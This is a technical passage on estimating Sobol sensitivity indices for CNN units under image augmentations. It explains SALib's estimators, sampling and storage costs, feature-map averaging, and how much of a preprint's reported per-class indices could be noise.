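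Bahr and colleagues trained a ResNet18 to sort pictures of welds into six categories. In the first of their two experiments, they altered a single picture 1,000 times, varying the brightness factor from 0 to 2, the rotation by up to 30 degrees either way and the tilt by up to 20. The output was the network's predicted probability on a logarithmic scale. Tilt had a first-order index of 0.37, brightness 0.171 and rotation 0.11. Interactions made up the remaining 0.349, and the largest, between brightness and tilt, was 0.162. The paper's discussion gives 0.03 as the influence of brightness and of rotation, but its table lists 0.03 as the interaction between the two, and the shares in the table add up to 1 on that reading.

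With a single photograph, all the variance comes from the augmentations, so the indices are easy to interpret. But they may not hold for another photograph, and Bahr and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to the rest of the dataset. An analysis that pools many photographs describes the unit's behaviour across all of them, but some of the variance then comes from differences between classes.

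Suppose a unit's average activation varies between classes with a variance of 8, and the alterations add a variance of 2 in every photograph, half of it due to grayscale. The index for grayscale is 0.5 in an analysis of one photograph but 1/10, or 0.1, in the pooled analysis, although the effect is the same. Indices from the two designs therefore cannot be compared directly. In this simple case, dividing the pooled index by the share of variance that does not come from class alone, here 0.2, recovers 0.5.

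Pooling can also cancel an effect. Suppose grayscale lowers an activation from 6 to 4 for frogs and raises it from 4 to 6 for televisions. If the two classes are equally common, the average is 5 with or without colour. The pooled first-order index for grayscale is then 0, and all the variance appears as an interaction between grayscale and class. An analysis of a single photograph from either class would give grayscale an index of 1. A unit can therefore have a low first-order index in a pooled study even if it responds to the augmentation in every photograph, because the direction of the response can depend on the content. The second-order index for the augmentation and the class would reveal this.

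### Images with too many alterations

In the Sobol analysis of the first set, every photograph is erased, rolled and blurred in some order, and some are also sharpened or turned grey. In the second set, a photograph may have its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue changed at once, as well as being rotated and partly blurred. Kharyuk and colleagues warn that too many alterations are likely to make images unrepresentative of the original data.

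The accuracy table gives a rough idea of how serious this could be. If each alteration removes the same proportion of correct answers in a stack as it does alone, AlexNet's accuracy would fall from 56 per cent to about 28 per cent after erasing, rolling and blur, and to 17 per cent if the image were also grey. With all seven augmentations of the second set, AlexNet's accuracy would be about 17 per cent and ResNet18's about 37 per cent. The true figures could be higher or lower, because the alterations may interact. It would be worth measuring accuracy on the stacked images before starting the rest of the analysis, since this would take little compute by comparison.

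Even when accuracy is low, the indices correctly describe how the unit responds to the images it received, but it may respond differently to ordinary photographs. For example, turning a clear picture of a frog grey may strongly affect a unit that detects the frog's green skin. If other augmentations have already blurred the frog and covered half of it, turning the image grey changes the activation less, and the grayscale index may be low.

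Narrower ranges would reduce the problem but could miss effects that appear only at greater strengths. Kharyuk and colleagues describe another remedy, an on/off switch for every augmentation. For each augmentation, the experimenter draws a number between 0 and 1 and applies the augmentation only if the number exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 turns each augmentation off in half of the runs. With five augmentations, an image then receives 2.5 on average, and only one image in 32 receives all five. Another one in 32 receives none, so the analysis includes some unaltered photographs.

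Switches would also make grayscale and blur easier to compare, because the index for blur would then include the difference between blurred and unblurred images, just as the index for grayscale includes the difference between grey and colour. Kharyuk and colleagues used the full set of switches only for their Shapley effects, arguing that switches make the inputs dependent. They computed their Sobol indices from the fully stacked images, where only augmentations without a strength setting, such as grayscale and the horizontal flip, could be off.

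## Estimating the indices from forward passes

Four activations were enough to calculate the exact indices of a unit with two on/off inputs. The preprint's inputs include a continuous blur strength, 1,000 classes and up to 5,040 orders, so nobody can run every combination. Kharyuk and colleagues therefore estimated the indices from a large sample of forward passes, each of which is one run of the network on one image.

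One could estimate the first-order index of blur directly from its definition by fixing the blur strength, averaging the activation over 1,000 random draws of all other inputs, and repeating this for 1,000 strengths. This would take a million forward passes for one variable and eight million for eight. The usual design needs far fewer because it compares pairs of passes that share some inputs.

### Building the input tables

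1. Draw two independent random tables, A and B, with N rows each. A row is a complete recipe for one image, with a column for each parameter of each augmentation and for the order, class and partition.
2. For each variable i, copy table A and replace column i with the same column of B. This gives the hybrid table ABᵢ. If the variable is a group, such as the four erasing parameters, replace all its columns together.
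3. If second-order indices are wanted, also build BAᵢ, a copy of B with column i from A.
4. Make an image from each row of each table, run the network on it once and record the activations.
5. Combine the activations from matching rows using the estimators below.

The hybrid table for grayscale takes its grayscale column from B and all its other columns from A. Suppose the first row of A specifies a colour image with a blur of σ = 0.4 and a roll of 30 pixels to the left, and the first row of B specifies a grey image with a blur of σ = 1.7 and a roll of 12 pixels to the right. The first row of the hybrid table then specifies a grey image with a blur of σ = 0.4 and a roll of 30 pixels to the left.

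SALib groups matching rows together, with the A row first, then the AB rows, the BA rows and the B row. Its analysis function requires the activations in the same order but checks only their number. If several processors share the work and return results in a different order, SALib will still produce indices, but they will be meaningless.

### The three estimators

In the formulas below, f(A) is the activation for a row of A, f(B) is the activation for the matching row of B, and the mean runs over all N rows. SALib estimates the first-order index as

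Sᵢ ≈ mean of f(B) × [f(ABᵢ) − f(A)], divided by V(y)

The images that produce f(B) and f(ABᵢ) share only variable i, so the product of their activations averages f₀² + Vᵢ, where f₀ is the mean activation. The images that produce f(B) and f(A) share no variables, so their product averages f₀². Subtracting the second average from the first leaves Vᵢ.

For the total index, SALib uses a formula that Jansen published in 1999:

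Tᵢ ≈ half the mean of [f(A) − f(ABᵢ)]², divided by V(y)

The variance of a quantity equals half the average squared difference between two independent draws of it. Here the two draws differ only in variable i, so the formula gives the variance due to variable i when all other variables are fixed, averaged over their settings.

The second-order estimator in SALib's code is

Sᵢⱼ ≈ mean of [f(BAᵢ) × f(ABⱼ) − f(A) × f(B)], divided by V(y), minus Sᵢ and Sⱼ

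The BAᵢ row takes variable i from A and the rest from B, while the ABⱼ row takes variable j from B and the rest from A. The two rows therefore have the same values of i and j and differ in every other variable. The mean divided by V(y) is the closed index of the pair, and subtracting the two first-order indices gives the interaction. This interaction estimate combines the errors of three estimates, so it is often less precise than a first-order index.

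### A check on the toy unit

The unit from the earlier example has an activation of 10 for the unaltered photograph, 8 with blur only, and 6 whenever the image is grey. A row of A and a row of B can each have four settings, which makes 16 equally likely pairs. In eight of them, both rows have the same grayscale setting, so the hybrid row is identical to the A row and adds nothing to either numerator. The table lists the other eight pairs, where "clear" means without blur.

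| A row | B row | Hybrid row | f(A) | f(B) | f(AB) | f(B) × [f(AB) − f(A)] | [f(A) − f(AB)]² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour, clear | grey, clear | grey, clear | 10 | 6 | 6 | −24 | 16 |
| colour, clear | grey, blurred | grey, clear | 10 | 6 | 6 | −24 | 16 |
| colour, blurred | grey, clear | grey, blurred | 8 | 6 | 6 | −12 | 4 |
| colour, blurred | grey, blurred | grey, blurred | 8 | 6 | 6 | −12 | 4 |
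| grey, clear | colour, clear | colour, clear | 6 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 16 |
| grey, clear | colour, blurred | colour, clear | 6 | 8 | 10 | 32 | 16 |
| grey, blurred | colour, clear | colour, blurred | 6 | 10 | 8 | 20 | 4 |
| grey, blurred | colour, blurred | colour, blurred | 6 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| **Sum** | | | | | | **36** | **80** |

For grayscale, the first-order numerator is 36/16 = 2.25 and the total numerator is 80/32 = 2.5. Dividing by the variance of 2.75 gives indices of 0.818 and 0.909, which match the exact values. For blur, the sums are 4 and 16, so the numerators are 0.25 and 0.5 and the indices are 0.091 and 0.182, which are also correct.

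The second-order estimator also works. Over the 16 pairs, the products f(BAᵢ) × f(ABⱼ) sum to 944 and the products f(A) × f(B) sum to 900. Dividing the difference of 44 by 16, and then by the variance of 2.75, gives a closed index of 1. Subtracting the first-order indices, 0.818 and 0.091, leaves a second-order index of 0.091. These results are exact only because every pair appears once, whereas a random sample would contain some pairs more often than others.

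### How SALib centres and scales the outputs

Before applying the formulas, SALib standardizes a unit's activations at a given location, using their mean and standard deviation across all the tables. It then divides each numerator by the variance of the A and B activations. The scaling doesn't affect the result, but subtracting the mean can greatly reduce the error of the first-order estimate.

The products in the table above range from −24 to 40, and their sum depends on large positive and negative numbers nearly cancelling. Subtracting the mean of 7.5 from every activation changes the eight products to 6, 6, 3, 3, 10, 2, 5 and 1. They still add up to 36, but all are positive and much closer together, so omitting or repeating a few pairs distorts the estimate less.

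Without centring, the error in the index grows with the mean activation. In a sample of 500 rows, chance alone typically makes the average of f(AB) for grayscale differ from the average of f(A) by about 0.1. This gap is multiplied by the mean of 7.5, which shifts the numerator by 0.75 and the index by 0.27. If the unit's activations were all higher by 100, the same gap would shift the index by about 3.9, although its true value would still be 0.818.

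*Monte Carlo estimators of first- and total-orders Sobol' indices* (Azzini, Mara and Rosati, 2020) shows the same problem in a test that adds 100 to the output of a standard function whose variance is about 14. The uncentred first-order estimates became much worse for the inputs that interact, but the total estimates did not change, because the constant cancels when one output is subtracted from another.

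In the rare case that all the A and B activations are identical but some hybrid row gives a different one, SALib issues a warning and reports every index as zero. A unit that responds to only a handful of images could therefore look completely insensitive.

### Keeping the photograph fixed

Jansen's formula assumes that the A image and the hybrid image differ only in variable i. The preprint does not include the choice of photograph among its input variables, so if the code draws a new photograph from the class for each pass, the squared difference also includes the effect of changing the photograph.

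Using an independent photograph for each forward pass would raise the total index of every variable. Suppose the choice of photograph adds a variance of 2.75 to the toy unit, as much as the two augmentations together. The total estimate for grayscale becomes (2.5 + 2.75) / 5.5 = 0.955, and a variable with no effect would get 2.75 / 5.5 = 0.5. First-order estimates would fall instead, because independent photographs add nothing to the average product in the numerator but increase the variance in the denominator.

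The preprint finds that the order of the augmentations has low first-order and high total indices. Interactions would produce that pattern, but so would using a new photograph in every pass. Giving the photograph its own column in A and B, or grouping it with the class, avoids this ambiguity.

### Quasi-random inputs

The rows of A and B can be quasi-random, meaning that they fill the space more evenly than random points do. The preprint used a Sobol sequence, which Sobol designed in 1967 for this purpose. In one column, the first eight values are 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.25, 0.375, 0.875, 0.625 and 0.125, so each eighth of the range contains exactly one. Eight random numbers would leave nearly three of the eighths empty on average. For a smooth function of a few variables, the error of an average over N quasi-random points shrinks almost in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for random points.

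The even spacing is complete when N is a power of two, so SALib's *Concise API Reference* recommends such a number. SALib randomly scrambles the sequence by default to avoid repeated values among the first points. Users can skip the early points instead, but the documentation advises against this because careless skipping can reduce accuracy.

Several of the preprint's variables are step functions of their columns. Grayscale, for example, is off for half of its column's range and on for the other half. A single step causes little trouble because a sample size that is a power of two puts the same number of points in each half. With N = 2¹⁷ (131,072) rows, each of the 1,000 classes also gets 131 rows, give or take one or two. With random sampling, the count would typically differ from that by about 11.

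Combinations of these variables are harder to cover. The first set of augmentations has 120 orders, which gives 120,000 combinations of class and order, or about one for each row of A. The second set has 5,040 orders and more than five million combinations, so 131,072 rows can include fewer than 3 per cent of them. Evenly spaced points help most when neighbouring points give similar activations, but neighbouring class numbers can represent unrelated objects, such as "television" (851) and "tennis ball" (852). The estimates are still valid, but for interactions between such variables they may be little better than estimates from randomly sampled points.

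Puy and colleagues note in the *sensobol* paper that random numbers may be more accurate than quasi-random numbers if high-order interactions are important. They still recommend quasi-random numbers as the safest choice for a function whose behaviour is unknown.

### Comparing the estimators

Many other formulas estimate the same indices. Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, tested eight for the total index. Earlier comparisons had mostly used a few fixed test functions, so their rankings could depend on the choice of function. Puy and colleagues instead ran 18,432 simulations in which they randomly varied the number of inputs (3 to 100), the total number of runs (10 to 1,000), the distributions of the inputs and the choice between random and quasi-random numbers. They assembled each test function at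 random from ten simple curves, one of them discontinuous, with varying numbers of two-input and three-input interactions.

Jansen's estimator was among the best, with a median correlation of about 0.9 between its ranking of the inputs and the true ranking. The estimators of Janon and Monod, Azzini and Rosati, and Razavi and Gupta also reached about 0.9. Three others reached only about 0.35, and the last about 0.2. All the estimators except Razavi and Gupta's were more accurate with quasi-random numbers.

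The weaker formulas often produced impossible values, below 0 or above 1. One, by Homma and Saltelli, adds f₀² to the variance and then subtracts the average of f(A) × f(AB). For grayscale in the toy unit, this gives 2.75 + 56.25 − 56.5 = 2.5. A 1 per cent error in that average changes the result by more than a fifth. Jansen's formula squares a difference, so its result can't be negative.

These results support SALib's choice of estimator for the total index, with some reservations. Puy and colleagues had no exact values to compare with, so they calculated the "true" indices using Jansen's estimator with a larger sample. They also used far fewer model runs than the millions of passes in the preprint, and the differences between estimators should be smaller with that many passes. They did not separately examine inputs with many unordered values, such as class.

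For the first-order index, there is a good case for a different formula. Azzini, Mara and Rosati proposed a pair of estimators that use all four kinds of row. In SALib's notation, the numerators are

first-order: 2 × sum of [f(BAᵢ) − f(B)] × [f(A) − f(ABᵢ)]

total: sum of [f(B) − f(BAᵢ)]² + [f(A) − f(ABᵢ)]²

and both have the denominator

sum of [f(A) − f(B)]² + [f(ABᵢ) − f(BAᵢ)]²

Every bracket is a difference, so adding a constant to the activations doesn't change the estimates. In the first-order numerator, both brackets compare images that differ only in variable i. The first-order estimate can never exceed the matching estimate of the total index, and the two are equal if the variable takes part in no interactions. SALib's formulas don't guarantee either of these properties.

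Azzini and colleagues repeated their test 100 times on a function with three inputs. The new first-order estimates varied less than the standard ones, even though the new method used 512 runs per repetition and the standard method used 640. Some of the standard estimates had a first-order index above the total index, while the new estimates could still fall slightly below zero. The two methods performed more similarly on total indices. In a test with ten inputs, the new formula was more accurate for total indices above about 0.55.

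The new estimators need the BA tables, which nearly double the number of passes compared with a design for first-order and total indices only. SALib requires these tables for second-order indices, but doesn't use them in its first-order and total formulas. The preprint's design therefore already provides all the activations the new estimators need.

### The number of passes

With d variables, the first-order and total indices need N(d + 2) forward passes: N for A, N for B and N for each of the d AB tables. Second-order indices add d more tables, for a total of N(2d + 2) passes. Each group of parameters counts as one variable.

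| Network | N | First set, d = 8 | Second set, d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet and ResNet18 | 2¹⁷ = 131,072 | 2,359,296 | 2,883,584 |
| VGG11 | 2¹⁵ = 32,768 | 589,824 | 720,896 |

For AlexNet and ResNet18, leaving out the second-order indices would reduce the first figure to 1,310,720. Treating all 12 parameters of the first set separately would instead raise it to 3,407,872. An N of 131,072 is large for the field. *Sampling from Gaussian Processes* (2025), which describes the same A, B and AB tables as common practice, mentions a few thousand rows. VGG11 had a quarter as many rows as the other two networks, so its estimates are generally less precise.

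Replicated designs, which reuse the same input values in a different arrangement, can reduce the number of forward passes. According to *Sensitivity analysis from a single input/output sample* (2023), they can give all the first- and second-order indices from 2N passes, whatever the number of variables. With N = 2¹⁷ that is 262,144 passes, a ninth of the preprint's number for its first set. The number of passes needed for the total indices would still grow with the number of variables.

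### Storage and running sums

Each pass produces the activations of every unit in the network, so analysing a thousand units takes no more passes than analysing one. Kharyuk and colleagues saved the activations and calculated the indices afterwards, which takes a lot of storage. VGG11 has 1,539,560 activations at its checkpoints. At 4 bytes each, one pass takes about 6.2 megabytes and 589,824 passes take about 3.6 terabytes. The total is about 1.9 terabytes for AlexNet and 5.2 for ResNet18.

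Storing them all is unnecessary, because the estimators consist of averages. With eight variables, a program can run the 18 images that belong to one row, add their contributions to a set of running sums, and delete the activations before starting the next row. For each activation in the network, it keeps

- the sum of f(A) + f(B) and the sum of their squares, for the mean and the variance
- the sum of f(A) × f(B)
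- for each variable, the sums of f(B) × [f(ABᵢ) − f(A)], [f(A) − f(ABᵢ)]², f(ABᵢ) − f(A) and f(BAᵢ) − f(B)
- for each pair of variables, the sum of f(BAᵢ) × f(ABⱼ)

That makes 3 + 32 + 28 = 63 sums. At 8 bytes each, they take about 0.8 gigabytes for all of VGG11, however many rows the program processes. The program uses the sums of simple differences to centre the results at the end, when it knows the mean. For example, the centred first-order numerator is the mean of f(B) × [f(ABᵢ) − f(A)] minus the product of the overall mean and the mean of f(ABᵢ) − f(A).

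Rounding errors can build up if a unit's mean is large compared with its variation, because the final step subtracts nearly equal numbers. Computing a rough mean from the first few rows and subtracting it from every later activation largely prevents this. Running sums also discard the individual rows that SALib resamples for its confidence intervals, so it helps to keep separate sums for several blocks of rows.

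Similar methods exist for large physical simulations. *Large scale in transit computation of quantiles for ensemble runs* (2019) cites Melissa, a program for sensitivity analysis that avoids intermediate files. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) develops a streaming algorithm for samples not arranged in A and B tables. SALib analyses one output at a time and needs all of that output's values at once, so an analysis with running sums requires separate code for the formulas.

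### From a feature map to one number

To compare whole units, Kharyuk and colleagues averaged each convolutional unit's indices over the locations of its feature map. A plain average gives every location equal weight, even those where the activation hardly varies.

Suppose a feature map has two locations. At the first, the activation has a variance of 100 and the index for blur is 0.1. At the second, the variance is 1 and the index is 0.9. The plain average of the indices is 0.5, while weighting each index by the variance at its location gives (100 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9) / 101 = 0.108. The weighted average describes the map as a whole better, because blur accounts for 10.9 of the 101 units of variance. The plain average measures blur's average share of the variance at a location, giving each location equal weight.

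The weighted version is the sum of the numerators over all locations, divided by the sum of the variances. A location where the activation never changes adds zero to both sums, so it does not need to be excluded. *Sensitivity indices for multivariate outputs* (2013) derives this measure from the covariance matrix of the outputs, which has the variances on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. The paper calls it the only "canonical" measure of its kind, partly because rotating the coordinates of the outputs does not change it. However, according to *Sobol' Matrices For Multi-Output Models With Quantified Uncertainty* (2025), no extension of Sobol indices to several outputs is generally accepted, and work that uses only the diagonal leaves the covariance between outputs unexamined.

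A third option is to average the activations over the feature map in each pass, then calculate one set of indices for that average. This can give completely different indices. If grayscale raises the activation by 2 on the left half of the map and lowers it by 2 on the right half, and nothing else has any effect, its index is 1 at every location. But the average activation doesn't change, so it shows no sensitivity to grayscale. *Efficient computation of Sobol' indices for stochastic models* (2016) makes the same point about models with random outputs, where averaging over the randomness first can remove an input's influence.

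### Rolling and moving patterns

The choice matters most for augmentations that move the content of an image, such as rolling. A convolutional unit's feature map largely shifts along with the image, a property called shift-equivariance. Rolling can therefore change the activation at every fixed location even though the unit still responds to the same pattern.

In a simple example, a feature map has five locations in a row, and a single photograph produces one peak, with zeros everywhere else. The photograph is in colour or grey with equal probability, and the peak has a height of 10 in colour and 6 in grey. Rolling moves the peak to any of the five locations with equal probability, and a peak that leaves one end returns at the other. The table compares the indices at any one location with those for the average over the map.

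| Output | Variance | Rolling, first-order | Grayscale, first-order | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation at one location | 11.04 | 0.928 | 0.014 | 0.058 |
| Average over the map | 0.16 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At a fixed location, almost all the variance in activation comes from whether the peak is there. The average over the map is 2 in colour and 1.2 in grey wherever the peak lies, so all its variance comes from the grayscale augmentation. Measuring only at single locations would therefore make the unit look highly sensitive to position and barely sensitive to colour.

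Weighting the locations by variance doesn't help, because all five have the same variance and the same indices. The missing information is in the covariances between locations, which are negative because when the peak is at one location, the other four activations are zero. The five variances add up to 55.2 and the covariances contribute −51.2, so the variance of the summed activations is 4, which is the variance of the peak's height.

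Pooling many photographs changes the first-order index but does not solve the underlying problem. Suppose the peak starts at a different random location in each photograph. At a fixed location, the activation averaged over photographs is then the same for every shift, so the first-order index for rolling is 0. The total index is still 0.986, because the effect of a shift now depends on the photograph.

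This may explain why the preprint's first-order indices for rolling form bars along the borders of the feature maps, while its Shapley effects, which include shares of interactions, are more uniform. Near the border, rolling brings in the seam between opposite edges of the photograph. The seam's position depends only on the shift, so it can have a consistent effect across photographs. Further inside, the effect of rolling depends mostly on what each photograph contains.

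To find out whether rolling changes the strength of a unit's response, an experimenter can use the average or maximum of the feature map as the output, or shift the map back by the same distance before calculating the indices. In AlexNet's first checkpoint, neighbouring locations are about 8 pixels apart, so the largest roll, 44 pixels, moves the pattern by five or six locations. Most shifts are not a whole number of locations, so the correction would be approximate. Similarly, after a horizontal flip, the map needs to be flipped back before the comparison.

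## Judging whether an estimate is more than noise

Each index is estimated from a limited number of rows, and a different set of rows would give a slightly different value. A reader can't interpret an index of 0.02 without knowing how much chance alone can change an index in that design. The preprint reports its class lists without confidence intervals, so readers have to work this out from the sample size.

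### The standard error of a small first-order index

The standard error of an estimate is the typical size of its random error. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 68 per cent of estimates fall within one standard error of the true value, and about 95 per cent within two.

SALib estimates a first-order index as the mean of f(B) × [f(ABᵢ) − f(A)] over N rows, divided by V(y). Suppose the true index is zero and the activations have a mean of zero, as they do after centring.

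1. f(B) has a mean square of V(y).
2. The difference in brackets has a mean square of 2TᵢV(y), because Jansen's total index is half that mean square divided by V(y).
3. If the two factors are independent, their product has a mean square of 2TᵢV(y)².
4. Averaging over N independent rows divides this by N, and dividing the estimate by V(y) cancels V(y)².

The square root of the result is the standard error:

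standard error of Sᵢ ≈ √(2Tᵢ / N)

The two factors are not fully independent because both use the value of xᵢ from table B. This matters little unless the activation varies much more at some values of xᵢ than at others. Azzini and colleagues derive the error of a close relative of SALib's estimator, and setting the index to zero in their formula gives the same expression.

A variable with strong interactions therefore has a noisy first-order index, even if it has no effect on its own. The table gives the standard error for three total indices at each of the preprint's two sample sizes. It also gives the largest estimate to expect among 1,000 units whose true index is zero, which is about 3.2 standard errors.

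| Total index | Standard error, N = 2¹⁵ | Largest of 1,000 | Standard error, N = 2¹⁷ | Largest of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0017 | 0.006 | 0.0009 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.0055 | 0.018 | 0.0028 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 0.0078 | 0.025 | 0.0039 | 0.013 |

An example in the *sensobol* paper can be used to check the formula. Puy and colleagues estimated the indices of a test function with eight inputs from N = 1,024 rows, and resampled the rows to get standard errors. Their estimator does not centre the outputs, so the mean square of f(B) is the variance plus the squared mean. The function has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.465, so the expression under the root is 3.15 times what it would be with centred outputs.

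| Input | Total index | Standard error from the formula | Standard error from resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.799 | 0.070 | 0.069 |
| x₂ | 0.243 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| x₃ | 0.035 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| x₄ | 0.011 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

The agreement for x₁ is closer than expected, because the formula is meant for small indices and the first-order index of x₁ is 0.724. Centring would have reduced all four standard errors by about 44 per cent.

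The formula assumes that the rows are plain random samples and that no small group of them dominates the average. Quasi-random rows usually give more accurate estimates, though perhaps not by much for variables such as class and order.

### Estimators that suit small indices

The weakness of SALib's formula is the factor f(B), which stays large even when the variable hardly matters. *Better estimation of small Sobol' sensitivity indices* (Owen, 2012) replaces that factor with a second difference. Both factors are then small for an unimportant variable, and the standard error falls to about 2T/√N. This method requires a third independent input table.

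One of Owen's tests compared the new estimator with a version that subtracts the true mean from one factor, much as SALib does. After allowing for the extra model runs, the new estimator was about eight times as efficient for an index of 0.048, but only about half as efficient for an index of 0.762. At a total index of 0.5, 2T/√N equals √(2T/N), so the advantage disappears.

The first-order formula by Azzini and colleagues also multiplies two differences. Its standard error is roughly T/√N, where T is the total index, or about 1.4 times that if the variable is on/off. This is half of SALib's error at a total index of 0.5 and less than a sixth of it at 0.05. Applying the formula to the existing activations could make the preprint's small indices much more precise.

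### Resampling, repeated runs and larger samples

The bootstrap estimates the error of an index from the N existing rows. It draws N rows at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all, and recalculates the index. The spread of the index over many such draws approximates its spread over new samples. This requires no further forward passes.

SALib keeps each row's activations together, makes 100 draws by default and returns 1.96 times the standard deviation of the estimates from those draws. The 95 per cent interval is the original estimate plus or minus that number. With 100 draws, the interval's width is uncertain by about 7 per cent. The interval also relies on the estimate's error being approximately normal. *Asymptotic normality and efficiency of two Sobol index estimators* (2013) proves that this is true in large samples for the estimator it studies, and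 supports the resulting intervals with numerical experiments.

A variable can be important even if the interval for its first-order index includes zero. In a model of population growth, Puy and colleagues found a first-order index of 0.028 for the growth rate, with an interval from −0.010 to 0.067. But the growth rate's total index was 0.760, with an interval from 0.737 to 0.781.

Overlapping intervals can also mislead, because the two indices may still differ. For x₁ in the table above, the first-order interval runs from 0.584 to 0.854 and the total interval from 0.728 to 0.868, although the true total index is known to be higher than the true first-order index. Puy and colleagues suggest a larger N. Another option is to calculate the difference between the two indices in each bootstrap draw. Both indices come from the same rows, so the interval for the difference accounts for the errors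 they share.

Averaging the indices over a feature map may reduce the noise only slightly. AlexNet's first checkpoint has 729 locations per unit, but all of them receive the same images, so their errors are related. The right way to estimate the noise in the average is to resample rows, average the indices over the map in each draw, and measure the spread of those averages.

The bootstrap treats rows as independent, so it ignores any gain in precision from quasi-random spacing. Repeated runs capture that gain. An experimenter can replace one run of 2¹⁷ rows with eight runs of 2¹⁴ rows, each with a newly scrambled Sobol sequence, and divide the standard deviation of the eight estimates by √8 to get the standard error of their mean. Azzini and colleagues repeated an analysis 100 times with evenly spread inputs. For Jansen's total index, the variance across the repeats was about half the value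 given by their formula for random rows.

The simplest check is to increase N. If an experimenter recalculates the indices from the first 2¹³ rows, then the first 2¹⁴ and so on, a real index settles at its true value, while a spurious one tends to shrink towards zero. But halving the error takes four times as many rows. For a total index of 0.5, a standard error of 0.001 requires a million rows, which means 18 million forward passes with eight variables and second-order indices.

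### Impossible values as a measure of noise

True Sobol indices are never negative, but when the true index is zero, about half of the estimates will be. A slightly negative estimate therefore doesn't indicate a mistake, and it helps show how large the noise is. If the lowest of 1,000 first-order estimates is −0.02, noise can probably produce +0.02 as well, so a unit with an estimate of +0.02 deserves no special attention. Replacing negative estimates with zero would discard this information and raise the average of pure noise from zero to 0.4 standard errors.

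A first-order index cannot exceed its total index in theory, so an estimate that does is a concern, but only when the gap is larger than the interval for the difference. Sampling error can also make the estimated first-order indices of one unit add up to more than 1, which the true indices cannot do, and it can push Jansen's estimate of a total index above 1.

### Rare and extreme activations

A unit whose activation never changes has no index, but a unit that is almost always zero does have one, and it can be misleading. Suppose a unit outputs 10 for one image in 10,000 and 0 for all others. With N = 2¹⁵, only about three rows of A and three rows of B activate it. Its variance is 0.01, so each row in which the B image and the hybrid image both activate the unit adds 100 / (32,768 × 0.01), or 0.3, to the first-order index. The estimate can therefore only be close to 0, 0.3, 0.6 and so on.

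If the true first-order index is zero and the total index is near 1, about one such unit in 3,000 gets a spurious first-order index of 0.3. Among 1,000 such units, the chance of at least one spurious index that large is 28 per cent. The formula gives a standard error of 0.008 for this unit, which is correct as an average over many runs, but almost every run has an error near zero and a rare run has a very large one. The bootstrap does not help either, because if no row in the sample activates the unit in both images, no resample contains such a row, and the interval is far too narrow.

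Huge activations cause a milder form of the same problem. Owen assumes that the mean fourth power of the output is finite, because otherwise the variance of the estimators may be infinite. A trained network meets this condition because its input pixels are bounded, and so its activations are too. But a few rows with huge activations can still dominate a sample of ordinary size.

One way to detect this is to compute the effective number of rows, (Σd²)² / Σd⁴, where d is each activation's deviation from the mean. For the unit above, this is about the number of images that activate the unit. For a bell-shaped output, it is a third of the sample size. An index estimated from ten effective rows should not appear in a ranking.

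When the output has a long tail, people may disagree about whether a Sobol index reflects an input's importance, even if the index is estimated perfectly. Puy, Lo Piano and Saltelli (2020), in *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?*, discuss a highly skewed function, the ratio of two random inputs, for which both total indices are 0.5462. Critics of variance-based methods use it to argue that the indices miss the greater importance of the input with the longer tail. Puy and colleagues reply that equal indices are reasonable if importance means contribution to variance.

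### The most sensitive classes

Kharyuk and colleagues computed the first-order index for the 1,000 units of the final layer, one for each class. For each of the 12 augmentations, they list the five classes with the highest index. Many of these indices are only 0.01 to 0.03.

If the total index is 0.5, noise alone would put the top class near 0.009 and the fifth near 0.007 in AlexNet and ResNet18, which had 2¹⁷ rows. Both values round to 0.01. At least 8 of AlexNet's 60 entries and 16 of ResNet18's are 0.01, so they are no higher than noise would produce in a list of insensitive classes. The same is true of entries of 0.02 in VGG11, which had 2¹⁵ rows. Entries of 0.02 or 0.03 in AlexNet and ResNet18 are above the noise level if the assumptions hold.

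Picking the top five also exaggerates their indices, since a class is more likely to make the list when its estimation error is positive. An experimenter can avoid this by using one half of the rows to choose the classes and the other half to estimate their indices.

Some entries are much more convincing. In AlexNet, the classes most sensitive to erasing are "screen" (0.06), "television" (0.05) and "monitor" (0.04), and all three also appear in ResNet18's list at 0.02. Kharyuk and colleagues point out that a screen resembles the blank rectangle that erasing leaves behind. A larger rectangle could therefore plausibly raise the output for "screen" whatever the photograph shows, and a first-order index measures this kind of consistent effect. However, these matches between the networks are weaker evidence than three independent matches would be. The three classes look alike, so their errors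 are probably related, and the two networks' errors could also be related if both analyses used the same images.

VGG11's lists contain a stranger pattern. "Cliff dwelling" leads for five of the seven augmentations in the second set:

| Augmentation | First-order index of "cliff dwelling" in VGG11 |
|---|---|
| Contrast | 0.12 |
| Saturation | 0.21 |
| Hue | 0.20 |
| Horizontal flip | 0.16 |
| Local blur | 0.20 |

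Similarly, "warthog" leads for both erasing (0.17) and sharpening (0.11), and it is in the grayscale list too.

### Errors that rise together

The first-order estimates for different variables are not independent, because SALib computes each one by multiplying the same f(B) by a difference that contains the same f(A). If f(A) happens to be low in the rows where f(B) is high, the term −f(A) × f(B) raises many of the estimates at once.

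The size of this effect follows from the same reasoning as the standard error. For two variables whose true first-order indices are near zero, the correlation between their errors is approximately

(share of variance from interactions that involve both) / (2 × √(TᵢTⱼ))

If both total indices are 0.5 and the interactions that involve both variables account for 0.4 of the variance, the correlation is 0.4. The highest possible value is 0.5. At a correlation of 0.5, a class that leads one list through noise alone has a roughly 13 per cent chance of reaching the top five of another, compared with 0.5 per cent if the errors were independent. Finding the same class at the top of several lists is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

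Ordinary noise of this kind still cannot explain the result for "cliff dwelling". With a standard error of 0.0055, an index of 0.12 is 22 standard errors above zero. For a single row to add 0.2 to the index, its f(B) and its difference would each have to be about 81 standard deviations.

Yet the values are also hard to accept as real. They add up to 0.89, which leaves 0.11 for the class of the photograph, the four other variables and all the interactions. That seems too little for a unit whose purpose is to separate one class from the others, especially since Kharyuk and colleagues found that the first-order index of the class variable rises towards the final layer.

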